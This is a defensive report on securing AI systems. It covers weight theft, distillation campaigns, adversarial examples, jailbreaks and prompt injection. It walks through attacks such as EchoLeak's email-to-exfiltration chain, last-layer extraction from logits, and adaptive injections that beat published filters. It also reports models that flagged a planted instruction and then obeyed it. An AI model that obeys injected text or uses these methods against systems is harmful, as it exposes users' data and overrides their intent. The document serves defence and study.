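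RAND sorted attackers into five categories by skill and resources. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND study, describes them as ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-funded state operations. Experts estimated how feasible each of 38 attack routes would be for each category, assuming the victim was an average technology company. RAND then defined five security levels to match the categories. A developer at level 3 should be able to withstand the third category, which includes criminal hackers and disgruntled employees. Eight of the routes were probably feasible only for the top two categories, so a developer aiming for level 3 can give them low priority.

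The feasibility scores are rough averages of expert opinion. The experts disagreed widely about spies, break-ins and compromised suppliers, but they agreed that insiders are a serious risk.

It is hard to tell which level the leading developers meet in 2026. A second RAND report, from July 2026, says that measures at the lower levels resemble practices that most frontier developers "might already be implementing", but this is a guess. A developer at Level 5 could plausibly withstand a top-priority operation by the most capable cyber powers. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* was only in its first revision in 2026, so it is unlikely that any developer already met it. 中财网's *美议员警告AI模型权重遭窃将威胁科技领先优势* (2026) reports that Ro Khanna, a member of the US Congress, wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI to ask how they protect their weights and what theft attempts they know of, which suggests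 that the companies had not already published clear answers.

### Known leaks

By 2024, RAND had counted one definite leak of a leading model's weights, and arguably a second. In March 2023, the weights of Meta's LLaMA appeared on a file-sharing network about a week after Meta began giving them to approved researchers. In January 2024, the head of the French developer Mistral confirmed that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked a compressed version of one of Mistral's models. Neither leak required a break-in, because both companies had already shared the files with outsiders.

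Outside intruders took model weights from NovelAI, a smaller company that sells AI-generated stories and pictures. NovelAI announced in October 2022 that somebody had broken into its code repositories, and its image models were soon circulating online.

No leading developer seems to have publicly confirmed a similar theft. 中财网 calls theft of complete weights relatively rare but names no case. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) mentions the 2024 indictment of a former Google engineer, but that case involved an insider and trade secrets, not a copied model. Some thefts may have gone unnoticed, because copying a file leaves the original in place. Many national security experts also told RAND that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

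### Limiting outgoing traffic

Large models are slow to steal over a slow connection, which gives the defender an advantage. The time needed is:

**seconds = size in bits ÷ bits per second**

One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so sending a terabyte of weights at one megabit (a million bits) per second takes 8 million seconds, or about 93 days. A thief can shorten this by rounding the weights before sending them or by choosing a smaller model.

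| What the thief sends | Size | At 1 megabit per second | At 1 gigabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 billion weights, 16 bits each | 1 terabyte | 93 days | 2.2 hours |
| The same weights rounded to 4 bits | 250 gigabytes | 23 days | 33 minutes |
| 70 billion weights, 16 bits each | 140 gigabytes | 13 days | 19 minutes |
| The same weights rounded to 4 bits | 35 gigabytes | 3.2 days | 5 minutes |
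| 8 billion weights, 4 bits each | 4 gigabytes | 9 hours | 32 seconds |

Rounding the weights makes a model slightly worse, but many thieves would accept that. It also requires the thief to run a program on the owner's machines, which gives the owner another chance to notice the theft.

A traffic limit only delays theft, so its value depends on how quickly somebody spots the intruder. At one megabit per second, the attacker who controlled LiteLLM's code repositories for 11 days could have sent about 119 gigabytes. That is 12% of the terabyte model, but more than three copies of the 35-gigabyte one. RAND warns that most state-backed groups stay hidden for years, so even the 93 days needed to send the terabyte model at that rate would not be long enough to catch them. The owner also needs an alarm on the total amount sent, because a slow transfer may never look unusual on any single day.

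The limit on outgoing data has to cover all the machines together. If a hundred servers hold the weights and each may send one megabit per second, an intruder who controls them all can send out a terabyte in about 22 hours.

A strict limit on outbound data suits training clusters and backup storage, which have little reason to send data to the internet, but not a busy public service. A provider that sends customers a trillion tokens a day, at about four bytes each, needs roughly 370 megabits per second for the text alone. At that speed, an intruder could send out a terabyte in six hours by disguising it as answers. The provider can put a separate server in front of the model and have it release only text that belongs to a recorded request, up to the length the request allowed.

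Limits on outbound data slow down legitimate work too. Engineers have to move weights between data centres, and a thief could exploit any exception made for them, so a second person should approve each one. The limits also can't stop somebody from carrying the weights out on a small drive. RAND points out that most people who use a model don't need to read its weights, so a developer can give them an interface that lets them query the model but not copy the weights. The developer should also delete spare copies, which often have weaker protection than the original.

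A company that runs an openly released model does not need these protections for the public weights, but it may want them for a version it has fine-tuned on private data.

### Calculating one layer from the answers

A language model's last layer turns its internal state, a list of numbers, into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The calculation is a multiplication:

**scores = W × h**

Here *h* is the internal state and *W* is the table of weights in the last layer. Suppose the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and *h* has 2,048 numbers. Each answer then comes with 50,000 scores, all computed from the 2,048 numbers in *h*. If somebody collects 3,000 full lists of scores, at most 2,048 will be independent, and the rest will be combinations of those. Counting the independent lists gives the model's width, which is the length of *h*. The lists also determine *W*, except for an unknown change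 of coordinates.

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Nicholas Carlini and other researchers used this method on commercial models. The interfaces showed only the few most likely tokens, but they let users raise a chosen token's score. The researchers used this to move other tokens into the visible list and work out their original scores. They recovered the last layer of two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for less than $20 in queries. They also found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that recovering its last layer would cost under $2,000. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make the attack harder.

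The last layer is only a small part of a large model. In a 500-billion-weight model with a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens and a width of 10,000, it has 2 billion weights, or 0.4% of the total. The method does not recover the other layers, so the attacker cannot run the model, though knowing the width helps the attacker estimate the model's size.

### Training an imitation on the answers

Imitation is much more useful to a competitor. In the simplest version, the competitor sends the target model many prompts, records the answers, and fine-tunes its own model to make those answers more likely. The competitor can also have its own model answer prompts, use the target model to grade those answers, and use the grades as rewards in training. This technique is called distillation, and developers also use it legitimately to make smaller versions of their own models.

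*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) accuses three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with the company's model Claude.

| Developer | Exchanges | Main targets, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, use of tools |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agents, coding, computer use, vision |
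| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, inoffensive answers to politically sensitive questions |

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and it says the developers got access through resellers that run large networks of accounts and replace any that are banned. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the developers' prompts with unrelated customers' requests. Anthropic identified the developers from IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other companies. It noticed MiniMax's campaign before the campaign had ended. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

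None of the three had replied publicly by the time TechInformed covered the accusation.

### Later accusations and the replies

Anthropic next described a larger campaign. According to a report carried by Euronext, Anthropic told two US senators in June that operators linked to Alibaba had generated more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. Alibaba did not immediately comment.

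In July the dispute moved to one model, Moonshot's Kimi K3. *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reports that the White House official Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 on a large scale. 华尔街见闻's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼* reports that a Moonshot employee, Randy Xia, joked in reply that building K3 in the 15 days after Fable's release would have been a world record. Xia dated Fable's release to 1 July, but Anthropic had launched it on 9 June, 37 days before K3 came out. Thirty-seven days is still very short for building a whole model, but it could be enough to fine-tune a nearly finished one on Fable's answers.

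Outside researchers said the accusation lacked evidence (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). China's commerce ministry also rejected it and said that many US companies have distilled Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, translated by CSET).

In September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) published a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese companies. It names Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun and Z.AI, and describes distillation as the core of their development strategy. China's foreign ministry called such accusations unfounded, and ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reports that four of the companies did not immediately respond.

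Some of the advisory's details are inconsistent. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, and the advisory dates R1 to early 2025. DeepSeek could have used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for later models. The list for Moonshot also includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released for anyone to download.

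Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government have all reported that Chinese developers used US models heavily and against the rules. This is fairly good evidence, although they may be relying partly on the same information. It is much less clear how much the copying helped. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in November that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Counting exchanges cannot establish that. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were under 1% of the total that Anthropic reported, and some traffic from these companies was ordinary use, such as MiniMax using Claude to write its own software, according to the advisory. A better test would compare two copies of a model, one trained with the collected answers and one without, but only the accused companies could easily run it.

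### Defences and their cost to honest users

A provider can check who its customers are before giving them access. Anthropic has tightened checks on accounts for students, security researchers and start-ups, because fraudsters used those accounts most. Honest applicants now face more paperwork, and any identity documents the provider keeps are another target for thieves, as they were at Mercor.

Rate limits on single accounts are less effective than they sound. The campaign that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba lasted 45 days, so the average account sent:

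**28,800,000 ÷ (25,000 × 45) ≈ 26 requests a day**

A programmer using a coding agent can exceed that in a morning. A limit low enough to stop the campaign would make the service useless to many paying customers. A shared limit for accounts that seem to belong together would be fairer, but the provider first has to identify them.

Providers therefore look for patterns across accounts. Anthropic found accounts that shared payment methods, coordinated their timing and sent variations of one prompt tens of thousands of times. The NSA, CISA and the FBI also suggest watching for new accounts that immediately reach their usage limits. But a company processing thousands of similar invoices or a researcher running a benchmark can look much the same. Suppose a service has 10 million honest accounts and 25,000 fraudulent ones, and its detector catches 90% of the fraudulent accounts while wrongly flagging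 0.1% of the honest ones. It will flag 22,500 fraudulent accounts and 10,000 honest ones. Automatically banning every flagged account would be a mistake, because nearly a third of them are honest.

A provider may not know how accurate its detector is. In *Inference-Layer Security*, Lee (2026) trained a detector on simulated sessions that included distillation, jailbreaks and other abuse. Its score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.993 against the true labels but 0.313 against the incomplete and mistaken labels that a real security team would have. A team with poor labels could therefore reject a good detector, though the simulation can't show how well such a detector would work on real traffic. Lee's detector also judges each session separately, so it doesn't cover the coordinated campaigns that Anthropic looks for.

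Less detailed outputs protect well against attackers calculating a model's weights, which requires precise scores, but less well against imitation. Oliynyk and colleagues note that attackers can sometimes copy a classifier almost exactly from its final answers alone. Many language model providers hide the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before answering, since it makes good training data. DeepSeek instead prompted Claude to reconstruct the reasoning behind a finished answer. Hidden reasoning can also leak through software flaws. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, October 2026) describes a flaw in OpenAI's method for shortening long conversations that let researchers at the security company Xint move reasoning between models. Withholding scores and reasoning also makes it harder for honest users to spot answers they should not trust.

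The three agencies also recommend subtly altering answers to suspected distillers to make those answers less useful as training data. This is the most troubling defence for honest users, because they may never find out that they were given worse code or medical information, whereas a user whose account is blocked can complain. In the example above, 10,000 honest customers would receive such answers. According to the advisory, some distillers already test the quality of answers to detect countermeasures. Providers should use this defence only on accounts that a person has reviewed, and never on answers where a mistake could hurt someone.

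A watermark may help to prove that a model was copied through its outputs, though it can't prevent the copying. The provider uses a secret rule to favour some words slightly over others, and a model trained on enough of its answers may pick up the same preference. Suppose the rule favours half of all tokens, and ordinary text uses that half 50% of the time. A sample of 10,000 tokens should then contain about 5,000 favoured ones, with a standard deviation of 50. If a suspected copy produces 5,200, that is four standard deviations above the expected count, which would happen by chance less than once in 30,000 samples. This probability is correct only if the tokens are independent, which they aren't in real text, so a real test needs samples of ordinary text for comparison. Rewording the answers before training can weaken the signal. A model might also pick up the preference without any deliberate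 copying, from watermarked answers that other people have posted online. The effect on honest users is small, although a strong watermark can make the writing slightly worse.

Sharing information helps providers catch campaigns spread across several services, and both Anthropic and the three agencies recommend it. But a wrongly flagged customer could then lose access to several services at once, so providers should share technical signs of a campaign instead of customers' conversations, and offer a way to appeal. Legal remedies are less developed. Osmonbekov (2026) noted in June that US export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation, and the House committee has since recommended penalising companies that do it.

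## Defending a deployed model against hostile inputs

Even if a company fully protects its weights and keys, strangers may still be able to mislead its model, because the model has to process input from them. An adversarial example harms whoever relies on the model's output. The user carries out a jailbreak but is usually the victim of a prompt injection, because the model follows a stranger's instructions using the user's access.

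### Adversarial examples

Researchers usually define an adversarial example as the solution to an optimisation problem:

**maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε**

Here *x* is the original input, *y* is the right answer, *f* is the model and *δ* is the attacker's change. *L* is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output gets further from the right answer, and *ε* caps the size of the change. For photographs, a common cap is about 3% of each pixel value's range, a change people hardly notice.

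Such small changes can matter because they add up. A very simple model might multiply each pixel value by a weight and sum the results. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If the weights average 0.001 in size and the attacker moves every value by 0.01 in the harmful direction, the sum shifts by 150,528 × 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 1.5, which could easily change the classification. In a deep network, the attacker uses the gradient to find the harmful direction for each value, takes a small step and repeats.

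Computing the gradient requires the weights. An attacker who sees only the model's outputs has to estimate it, and testing one pixel value at a time would take over 150,000 queries for a single step. Better methods need far fewer, but Grosse and colleagues concluded from their 2023 survey that researchers studying these attacks still assume an impractical number of queries. An attacker can also compute the change using a different model and hope that it fools the target too.

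Criminals have less reason than researchers to stay within the cap. The phishers described earlier could visibly blur a logo, as long as victims still recognised it.

Text is harder to attack with gradients because words can't be changed by tiny amounts. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes a well-known method that makes 512 queries in each of 500 steps, or 256,000 queries, to find a string of 20 tokens. The paper calls current gradient attacks on language models unreliable and says that skilled people routinely do better. A company that runs an openly released model should still take these attacks seriously, because anyone can download the weights.

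The best-supported defence for image models is to train them on attacks. For each batch, the training program searches for the most damaging change to the images within the allowed limit, then adjusts the model to answer correctly anyway. This protects only against the kind of change used in training, so a phishing detector that withstands invisible pixel changes may still miss a cropped logo.

### Jailbreaks

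Most jailbreaks are written in ordinary language. For example, the user puts a forbidden request inside a story or claims a professional need for the answer. Jailbreaking a shop's assistant may lead to nothing worse than an embarrassing screenshot, but a model with detailed knowledge of hacking or weapons could do real damage.

A jailbreak's harm is often in the model's answer, so the developer can't prevent it by taking away the model's tools. The remaining defenses are training, filters on questions and answers, and action against accounts that repeatedly attempt jailbreaks. Defenders have more options against prompt injection, because an injected instruction usually does harm through an action the model takes, and developers can restrict those actions.

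### EchoLeak, from an email to exposed data

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search an employee's emails and files. Researchers at the company Aim Security found it, and Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, trace the attack step by step:

1. The attacker emails an employee. The text reads like a business request to a person, so Microsoft's classifier for injected instructions does not flag it.
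2. Later, the employee asks Copilot about something confidential. The retrieval software selects the email as relevant and gives it to the model along with internal files.
3. The model follows the instructions in the email. It writes confidential details into a web address and puts that address in its answer as the location of an image. The email also tells it not to mention the email.
4. A filter that removes outside links misses this one, because the link is in a less common format.
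5. The employee's software tries to load the image automatically. A browser rule blocks unknown sites, so the address points to a Microsoft Teams service on the approved list, which passes the request on to the attacker's server.

The employee does not have to click anything, and sees at most a broken image.

Aim Security reported the EchoLeak flaw in early 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, a month before public disclosure. Microsoft rated its severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*. Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers that used the flaw. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind. It did target a real product, but the only known attackers were researchers.

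The classifier, the link filter and the browser rule each had to recognise something bad, and each missed a variant. The attack also needed a stranger's text and confidential files in the same context, plus a way to send data out. Removing any one of these would have stopped it, whatever the email contained. For example, Microsoft could have excluded outside emails from the context for questions about internal files, though some answers would have been less complete.

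Security researchers demonstrated a similar attack, ShadowLeak, on ChatGPT's Deep Research tool when it had access to a user's Gmail account. The agent itself visited the attacker's web address from the provider's servers, so a company that monitored its employees' browsers and computers might have seen nothing. The provider fixed the flaw in August 2025.

### Planted documents and false memories

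An attacker can also leave text where a model will later retrieve it. Retrieval software commonly converts each document into a list of numbers representing its meaning and picks the documents closest to the question. A planted document therefore has to resemble the expected question and carry a false answer or an instruction. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (Apurba, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) cites one attack that succeeded almost every time against undefended systems and another that needed only one crafted document per question.

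Their own tests used a system that assesses network traffic by looking up similar past traffic. When the system retrieved a single document, hidden instructions changed the verdict in 35% to 55% of cases. When it retrieved several, the rate fell to between 0.6% and 2.4%, presumably because the genuine documents outweighed the planted one. This defence against false answers is easy to implement, but it would not have stopped EchoLeak, in which the malicious email was among genuine files.

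Apurba and colleagues also compared each document with typical documents under the same label and moved mismatches down the ranking. Recovery, measured against performance on clean data, was complete when 1% of the collection was poisoned and 57% when 30% was poisoned. For some tasks, however, the simplest protection against poisoned retrieval is to avoid using retrieval. Even without an attack, this system scored only about 0.27 out of 1, while an ordinary classifier with no document collection scored 0.68 on the same questions.

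A company that needs its model to retrieve documents should control who can add them and record where each one came from. The search index may hold its own copy of a page, so deleting a poisoned page from the website may not end the attack.

Many assistants now keep notes about a user between conversations, and a false note can affect answers for months. In February, Microsoft (2026) described companies that hid instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. Clicking the button opens the user's assistant with a prefilled request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft checked links in emails for 60 days and found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies. All were real businesses rather than criminal groups, and free tools for making such buttons were already available.

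Those are attempts, and Microsoft does not say how many assistants stored the advertisement. It says the attempts varied in effectiveness between assistants and over time. The method is hard to defend against because the instruction arrives as if the user had typed it, so software that accepts the user's instructions will accept this one too. An assistant is safer if it asks the user before saving anything from a pre-filled link or an outside document. It should also show its saved notes and where they came from, so that the user can delete a false one.

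### Attempts and successes outside tests

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) ran one of the first large-scale searches for planted instructions, described in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses for nearly 4,000 typical phrases and checked the matches, which left 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in every million. Two other search services added about 3,300 more.

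Many of these were not attacks in the usual sense. Roughly 4,000 were meant to protect a site's content from AI systems, 3,000 to identify AI bots, and about 1,500 to improve somebody's reputation. The most common one was a request for random numbers. Most of these inputs were in parts of the page that people never see.

Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 of the instructions on 13 models, in four formats, by asking for a summary of each page. The models followed the instructions in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was 0.6% for closed commercial models and reached 8% for small models reading plain text. In six runs, a model pointed out the malicious instruction and followed it anyway. The models had no tools and the task was always a summary, so these figures do not show how often an agent would take a harmful action.

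Google ran a similar search and found mostly pranks, self-promotion and attempts to keep AI agents away. A few pages tried to steal data or delete the reader's files, but these looked like experiments. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google did not publish the counts, so the rise could be from a very small number. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that researchers at the security company Forcepoint saw the same templates on several domains and suspected organised tooling. Neither team found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

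These searches look for known phrases on public pages. They would miss a carefully worded private email like the one in EchoLeak, so they measure crude attacks better than skilled ones.

The best-documented successful attack of 2026 involved Cline, a coding agent. Its developers used an AI system to sort bug reports on GitHub. According to SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised*, any GitHub user could trigger this system by opening a report, and the system was allowed to run commands and edit files. It also shared temporary storage with the system that published new versions of Cline. An attacker could therefore use a crafted report to reach the publishing credentials in a few steps.

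The security researcher Adnan Khan publicly disclosed this weakness on 9 February. On 17 February, someone used a stolen credential to release a version of Cline that also installed another AI agent, OpenClaw. The release stayed available for about eight hours. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports an estimate of 4,000 downloads, though the number of machines may differ. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* records that Cline said OpenClaw was not malicious and reported finding no evidence of exposed user data.

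The unauthorised release certainly happened, and prompt injection probably played a part in it. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) traces the break-in to a bug report with an injection in its title, but SafeDep notes that nobody has publicly confirmed exactly how the credential was stolen. One probable success and thousands of crude attempts are consistent with the gap described earlier between expert fears and recorded incidents. Coker (2026) also reports this gap in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

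### What happens when attackers adapt

Developers have often tested defences against a fixed list of known attacks. Nasr and colleagues instead attacked twelve published defences with methods adapted to each one. In their search method, a program writes candidate inputs, tries them on the defended system, scores the results and uses the best to build the next round. They also held a competition with more than 500 human participants.

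| Defence | How it works | Success of fixed attacks | Success after adapting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching | Mark the trusted text, or repeat the user's request after the untrusted text | As low as 1% | Over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of injection | 2% | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | A separate model flags suspicious text | No comparable figure | Over 90% |
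| PIGuard | A separate model flags suspicious text | No comparable figure | 71% |
| MELON | Repeats the run without the user's request and flags actions that still occur | No comparable figure | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the method |

These rows cover only prompt injection. Defences against jailbreaks did no better. The adaptive attacks beat a prompt-based defence 98% of the time and a training-based one 100% of the time.

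Repeating the user's request failed because successful attackers presented the harmful step as something the model had to do first, rather than telling it to ignore the request. The filters had a related problem. Many successful inputs looked like routine office notes, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also block many real ones.

Some of the automated attacks saw the filter's confidence score after every attempt, and the researchers set no tight limit on computing power. Someone who plants text on a web page and waits gets much less feedback, although anyone can open an account with a popular assistant and practise on it first. The last column therefore shows what a determined attacker can achieve, but it doesn't reliably predict how many attacks will succeed in practice.

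Training on a larger collection of attacks may not help either. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports research in which training on more injections left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection may contain one attack repeated many times. Instructions planted on real websites are also repetitive, with 54 templates accounting for 95% of those that Khodayari and colleagues found.

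Fixed tests can also rank defences misleadingly. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models as agents that run commands on a computer. Planted instructions succeeded in 19.6% of runs on average, ranging from 3.2% for the best model to 41.9% for the worst. On a harder subset, attacks succeeded 58.2% of the time without a defence, about 44% with filters, and 14.3% with warnings added to the agent's own instructions. Warnings did best on this fixed test, but defences based on prompts were among the easiest to break once attackers adapted.

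A low success rate offers limited protection if an attacker can keep trying. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore et al., 2026) quotes Anthropic's results for an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, used as a coding agent. Attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one in a hundred attempts would succeed over 99% of the time, so some targets must have been much harder than others. Limiting repeated attempts is still worthwhile, although an attacker can spread them over many emails or accounts.

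Filters and training remain useful against crude attacks, which make up most of what people have found on the web, and they are the main protection against jailbreaks. But they can't guarantee that a model will ignore an injected instruction. Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that indirect prompt injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on."

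### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

Even when text is marked as untrusted, the model still decides what to do with it. A stronger approach uses separate software to keep that text away from decisions about actions. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes CaMeL, a system with two models. One receives the user's request and writes a short program that sets out the steps. The other extracts information from the untrusted material but cannot change the steps or use tools.

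Suppose an employee asks an assistant that uses CaMeL to find the latest invoice and forward it to the accounts department. A planning model writes a program that searches for the invoice, takes the accounts address from the company directory and sends the file. If the invoice contains an instruction to send every customer record to a stranger, the program has no step for doing so. The text can still affect the information that a second model extracts from the invoice, such as the amount due, so CaMeL tracks where each piece of information came from and checks it before an action uses it.

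Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a standard set of 97 office and banking tasks with planted attacks, and that no attack of the kind it was designed to stop succeeded. The undefended agent completed 84% of the tasks, and CaMeL used nearly three times as much text. A loss of seven percentage points is modest for many businesses, but AgentDojo's attacks were fixed in advance, and a company's own tasks may fit the method less well.

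The method is least suitable when the user wants the assistant to act on what a stranger wrote. If the user asks it to "read my emails and accept any meeting invitations," for example, its actions have to depend on the content of the emails. The system can ask the user to approve each action, but people who see twenty requests a day may stop reading them.

### Limiting what the model may do

A permission limit works even when the model follows an attacker's instructions. Suppose a hidden instruction causes a shop's assistant to try to send all customers' orders to an outside address. If the assistant's account can open only the records of the logged-in customer, the database rejects the request for everyone else's. The code that checks permissions does not process the attacker's text, so rewording the attack does not help. The attacker has to find a bug in the check or a harmful action that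 the assistant's permissions allow.

This is why limits belong in the database, the tools and the network rather than in the model's instructions. The shop could give its assistant these:

- It can read the current customer's orders and nobody else's.
- It can issue refunds up to $50, and a member of staff approves larger ones.
- It can't run commands or send email, and the chat window loads images only from the shop's own site.

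Cline's bug sorter lacked these limits. It only needed to read reports and add labels, but it could also run commands and reach storage shared with the release system. With only the two permissions it needed, it would have given the attacker no way to reach that system. Such limits would also reduce the damage from the malicious chat templates described earlier.

Some products add a checking layer to an existing agent. Progent, for example, checks each tool call against rules about which tools the agent may use and with what arguments. Narisetty and colleagues tested it three times on part of AgentDojo, using a small 7-billion-parameter model. Both columns show results under fixed attacks, first without Progent and then with it.

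| Application | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% → 1.9% | 31.9% → 31.9% |
| Slack (team chat) | 58.3% → 10.8% | 47.5% → 20.8% |
| Workspace (email and calendar) | 0% → 0% | 56.3% → 28.5% |
| Average | 25.8% → 4.2% | 45.2% → 27.1% |

In banking, Progent stopped nine attacks in ten without reducing the number of completed tasks. In the email and calendar application, it halved the number of completed tasks and prevented no attacks, because the small model already ignored the planted instructions. Progent also needed about 15 times as many calls to a language model, which it uses to write and update its rules. A company that knows exactly what its assistant is for can avoid many of these problems by writing the rules by hand.

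The researchers then tried an adaptive attack, which disguised the harmful action as a routine step so that Progent would loosen its rules. The attack success rate fell to 2.6%, probably because the politer wording was also less persuasive to the agent. The test used one handwritten attack on one weak model and was run by a company that builds such defences, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive. Nobody has yet tested permission systems against attacks comparable to those that broke the twelve defences above.

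Rules like these are harder to write for agents with broad access to a computer. In the INFUSE tests by Nguyen and colleagues, for example, every action went through one general tool for running commands. It is easy to write a rule that distinguishes reading the calendar from sending money, but harder to write one that distinguishes a harmless command from a harmful one when both copy a file. For such agents, it is better to limit the machine by keeping passwords off it, blocking most outgoing connections and letting the agent change only a copy of the files.

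Permission limits also fail to prevent some harms. An injected instruction can make an assistant write a false summary or recommend a bad product without making a tool call that a rule could block. CaMeL does not cover this, as its paper acknowledges. The paper also shows that small amounts of data can leak indirectly, for instance through whether a step fails. Every system of this kind also depends on labelling sources correctly. If a user pastes in a stranger's text, or clicks one of the "Summarize with AI" buttons that Microsoft found, the software will treat the attacker's words as the user's own.

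*Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) responds to the objection that such systems cannot guarantee security because they still leave some decisions to a model or a person. It argues that the systems show clearly which decisions those are. This helps when a company tests its assistant, because testers can concentrate on the few places where hostile text can still change an action.

Those testers should know how the defences work and have time to adapt, as a serious attacker would. They should also run ordinary tasks, since an assistant that refuses everything would pass a security test. If 300 varied attempts all fail, the success rate for attempts of that kind is probably below 1%, but a cleverer attack could still work the first time. The company should repeat the test whenever it gives the assistant a new tool, because an injection that could only spoil an answer before may now make the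 assistant spend money.

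## Dividing a defence budget and planning recovery

Few organisations can afford every defence described so far, so they need a way to compare them. The usual method is to estimate the expected loss from each attack, which is the chance that it succeeds in a given year multiplied by what it would cost. Grosse and colleagues note that companies adopt a defence only if it costs less than the damage they expect from the attack. That test is too generous, because few defences remove the whole risk. A company should compare the cost with the part of the loss that the defence would prevent:

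**yearly saving = probability of the attack × loss × share of the risk removed**

### The calculation with invented figures

Suppose a company is choosing between better protection for its keys and a programme to check for backdoors. The probabilities, losses and prices in the examples below are invented.

| | Credential theft | Backdoor, low estimate | Backdoor, high estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
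| Probability in a year | 20% | 0.2% | 2% |
| Loss | $1 million | $50 million | $50 million |
| Expected loss | $200,000 | $100,000 | $1 million |
| Share of the risk removed | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| Yearly saving | $120,000 | $50,000 | $500,000 |

Whether protecting keys or checking for backdoors saves more depends on a probability that nobody has measured. Protecting keys saves more than twice as much at the low estimate, but checking for backdoors saves four times as much at the high estimate.

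The backdoor checks save $25 million times the probability, which equals $120,000 when the probability is 0.48%. The ranking changes at that point, so the company only has to judge whether the real probability is above or below 0.48%, not guess an exact figure. If the checks cost $40,000 a year, they pay for themselves at any probability above 0.16%.

The company can also put a price on better information. Suppose it can afford only one of the two controls and thinks 0.2% and 2% are equally likely. It should choose the backdoor checks, which would save $275,000 on average. If it first learned that the true figure was 0.2%, it would protect keys instead and save $70,000 more. That case has a 50% chance, so learning the true figure is worth up to $35,000 a year. Testing how many planted documents its screeners catch would probably cost less, though it would only narrow the range.

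The method treats a 0.2% chance of losing $50 million the same as a 10% chance of losing $1 million, since the expected loss is $100,000 a year in both cases. A company worth $20 million would survive the smaller loss but not the larger one, so it should spend more on preventing the larger one than the method suggests. The method also ignores how attackers respond to defences. As Grosse and colleagues point out, attackers also weigh costs against benefits, so a thief who can no longer steal a key may try the chat window instead.

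### Three defenders

The same attacks cost different organisations very different amounts. The table uses invented figures to compare the expected losses of a shop that rents a model for its assistant, a firm that fine-tunes an open model and runs it on its own servers, and a developer of frontier models (the most capable ones). The developer's losses include harm to people outside the company.

| Attack | Rents a model | Fine-tunes an open model | Develops frontier models |
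|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen credential | 20% × $500,000 = $100,000 | 20% × $1 million = $200,000 | 20% × $20 million = $4 million |
| Malicious package | 5% × $1 million = $50,000 | 5% × $2 million = $100,000 | 5% × $100 million = $5 million |
| Harmful prompt injection | 10% × $1 million = $100,000 | 10% × $1 million = $100,000 | 10% × $20 million = $2 million |
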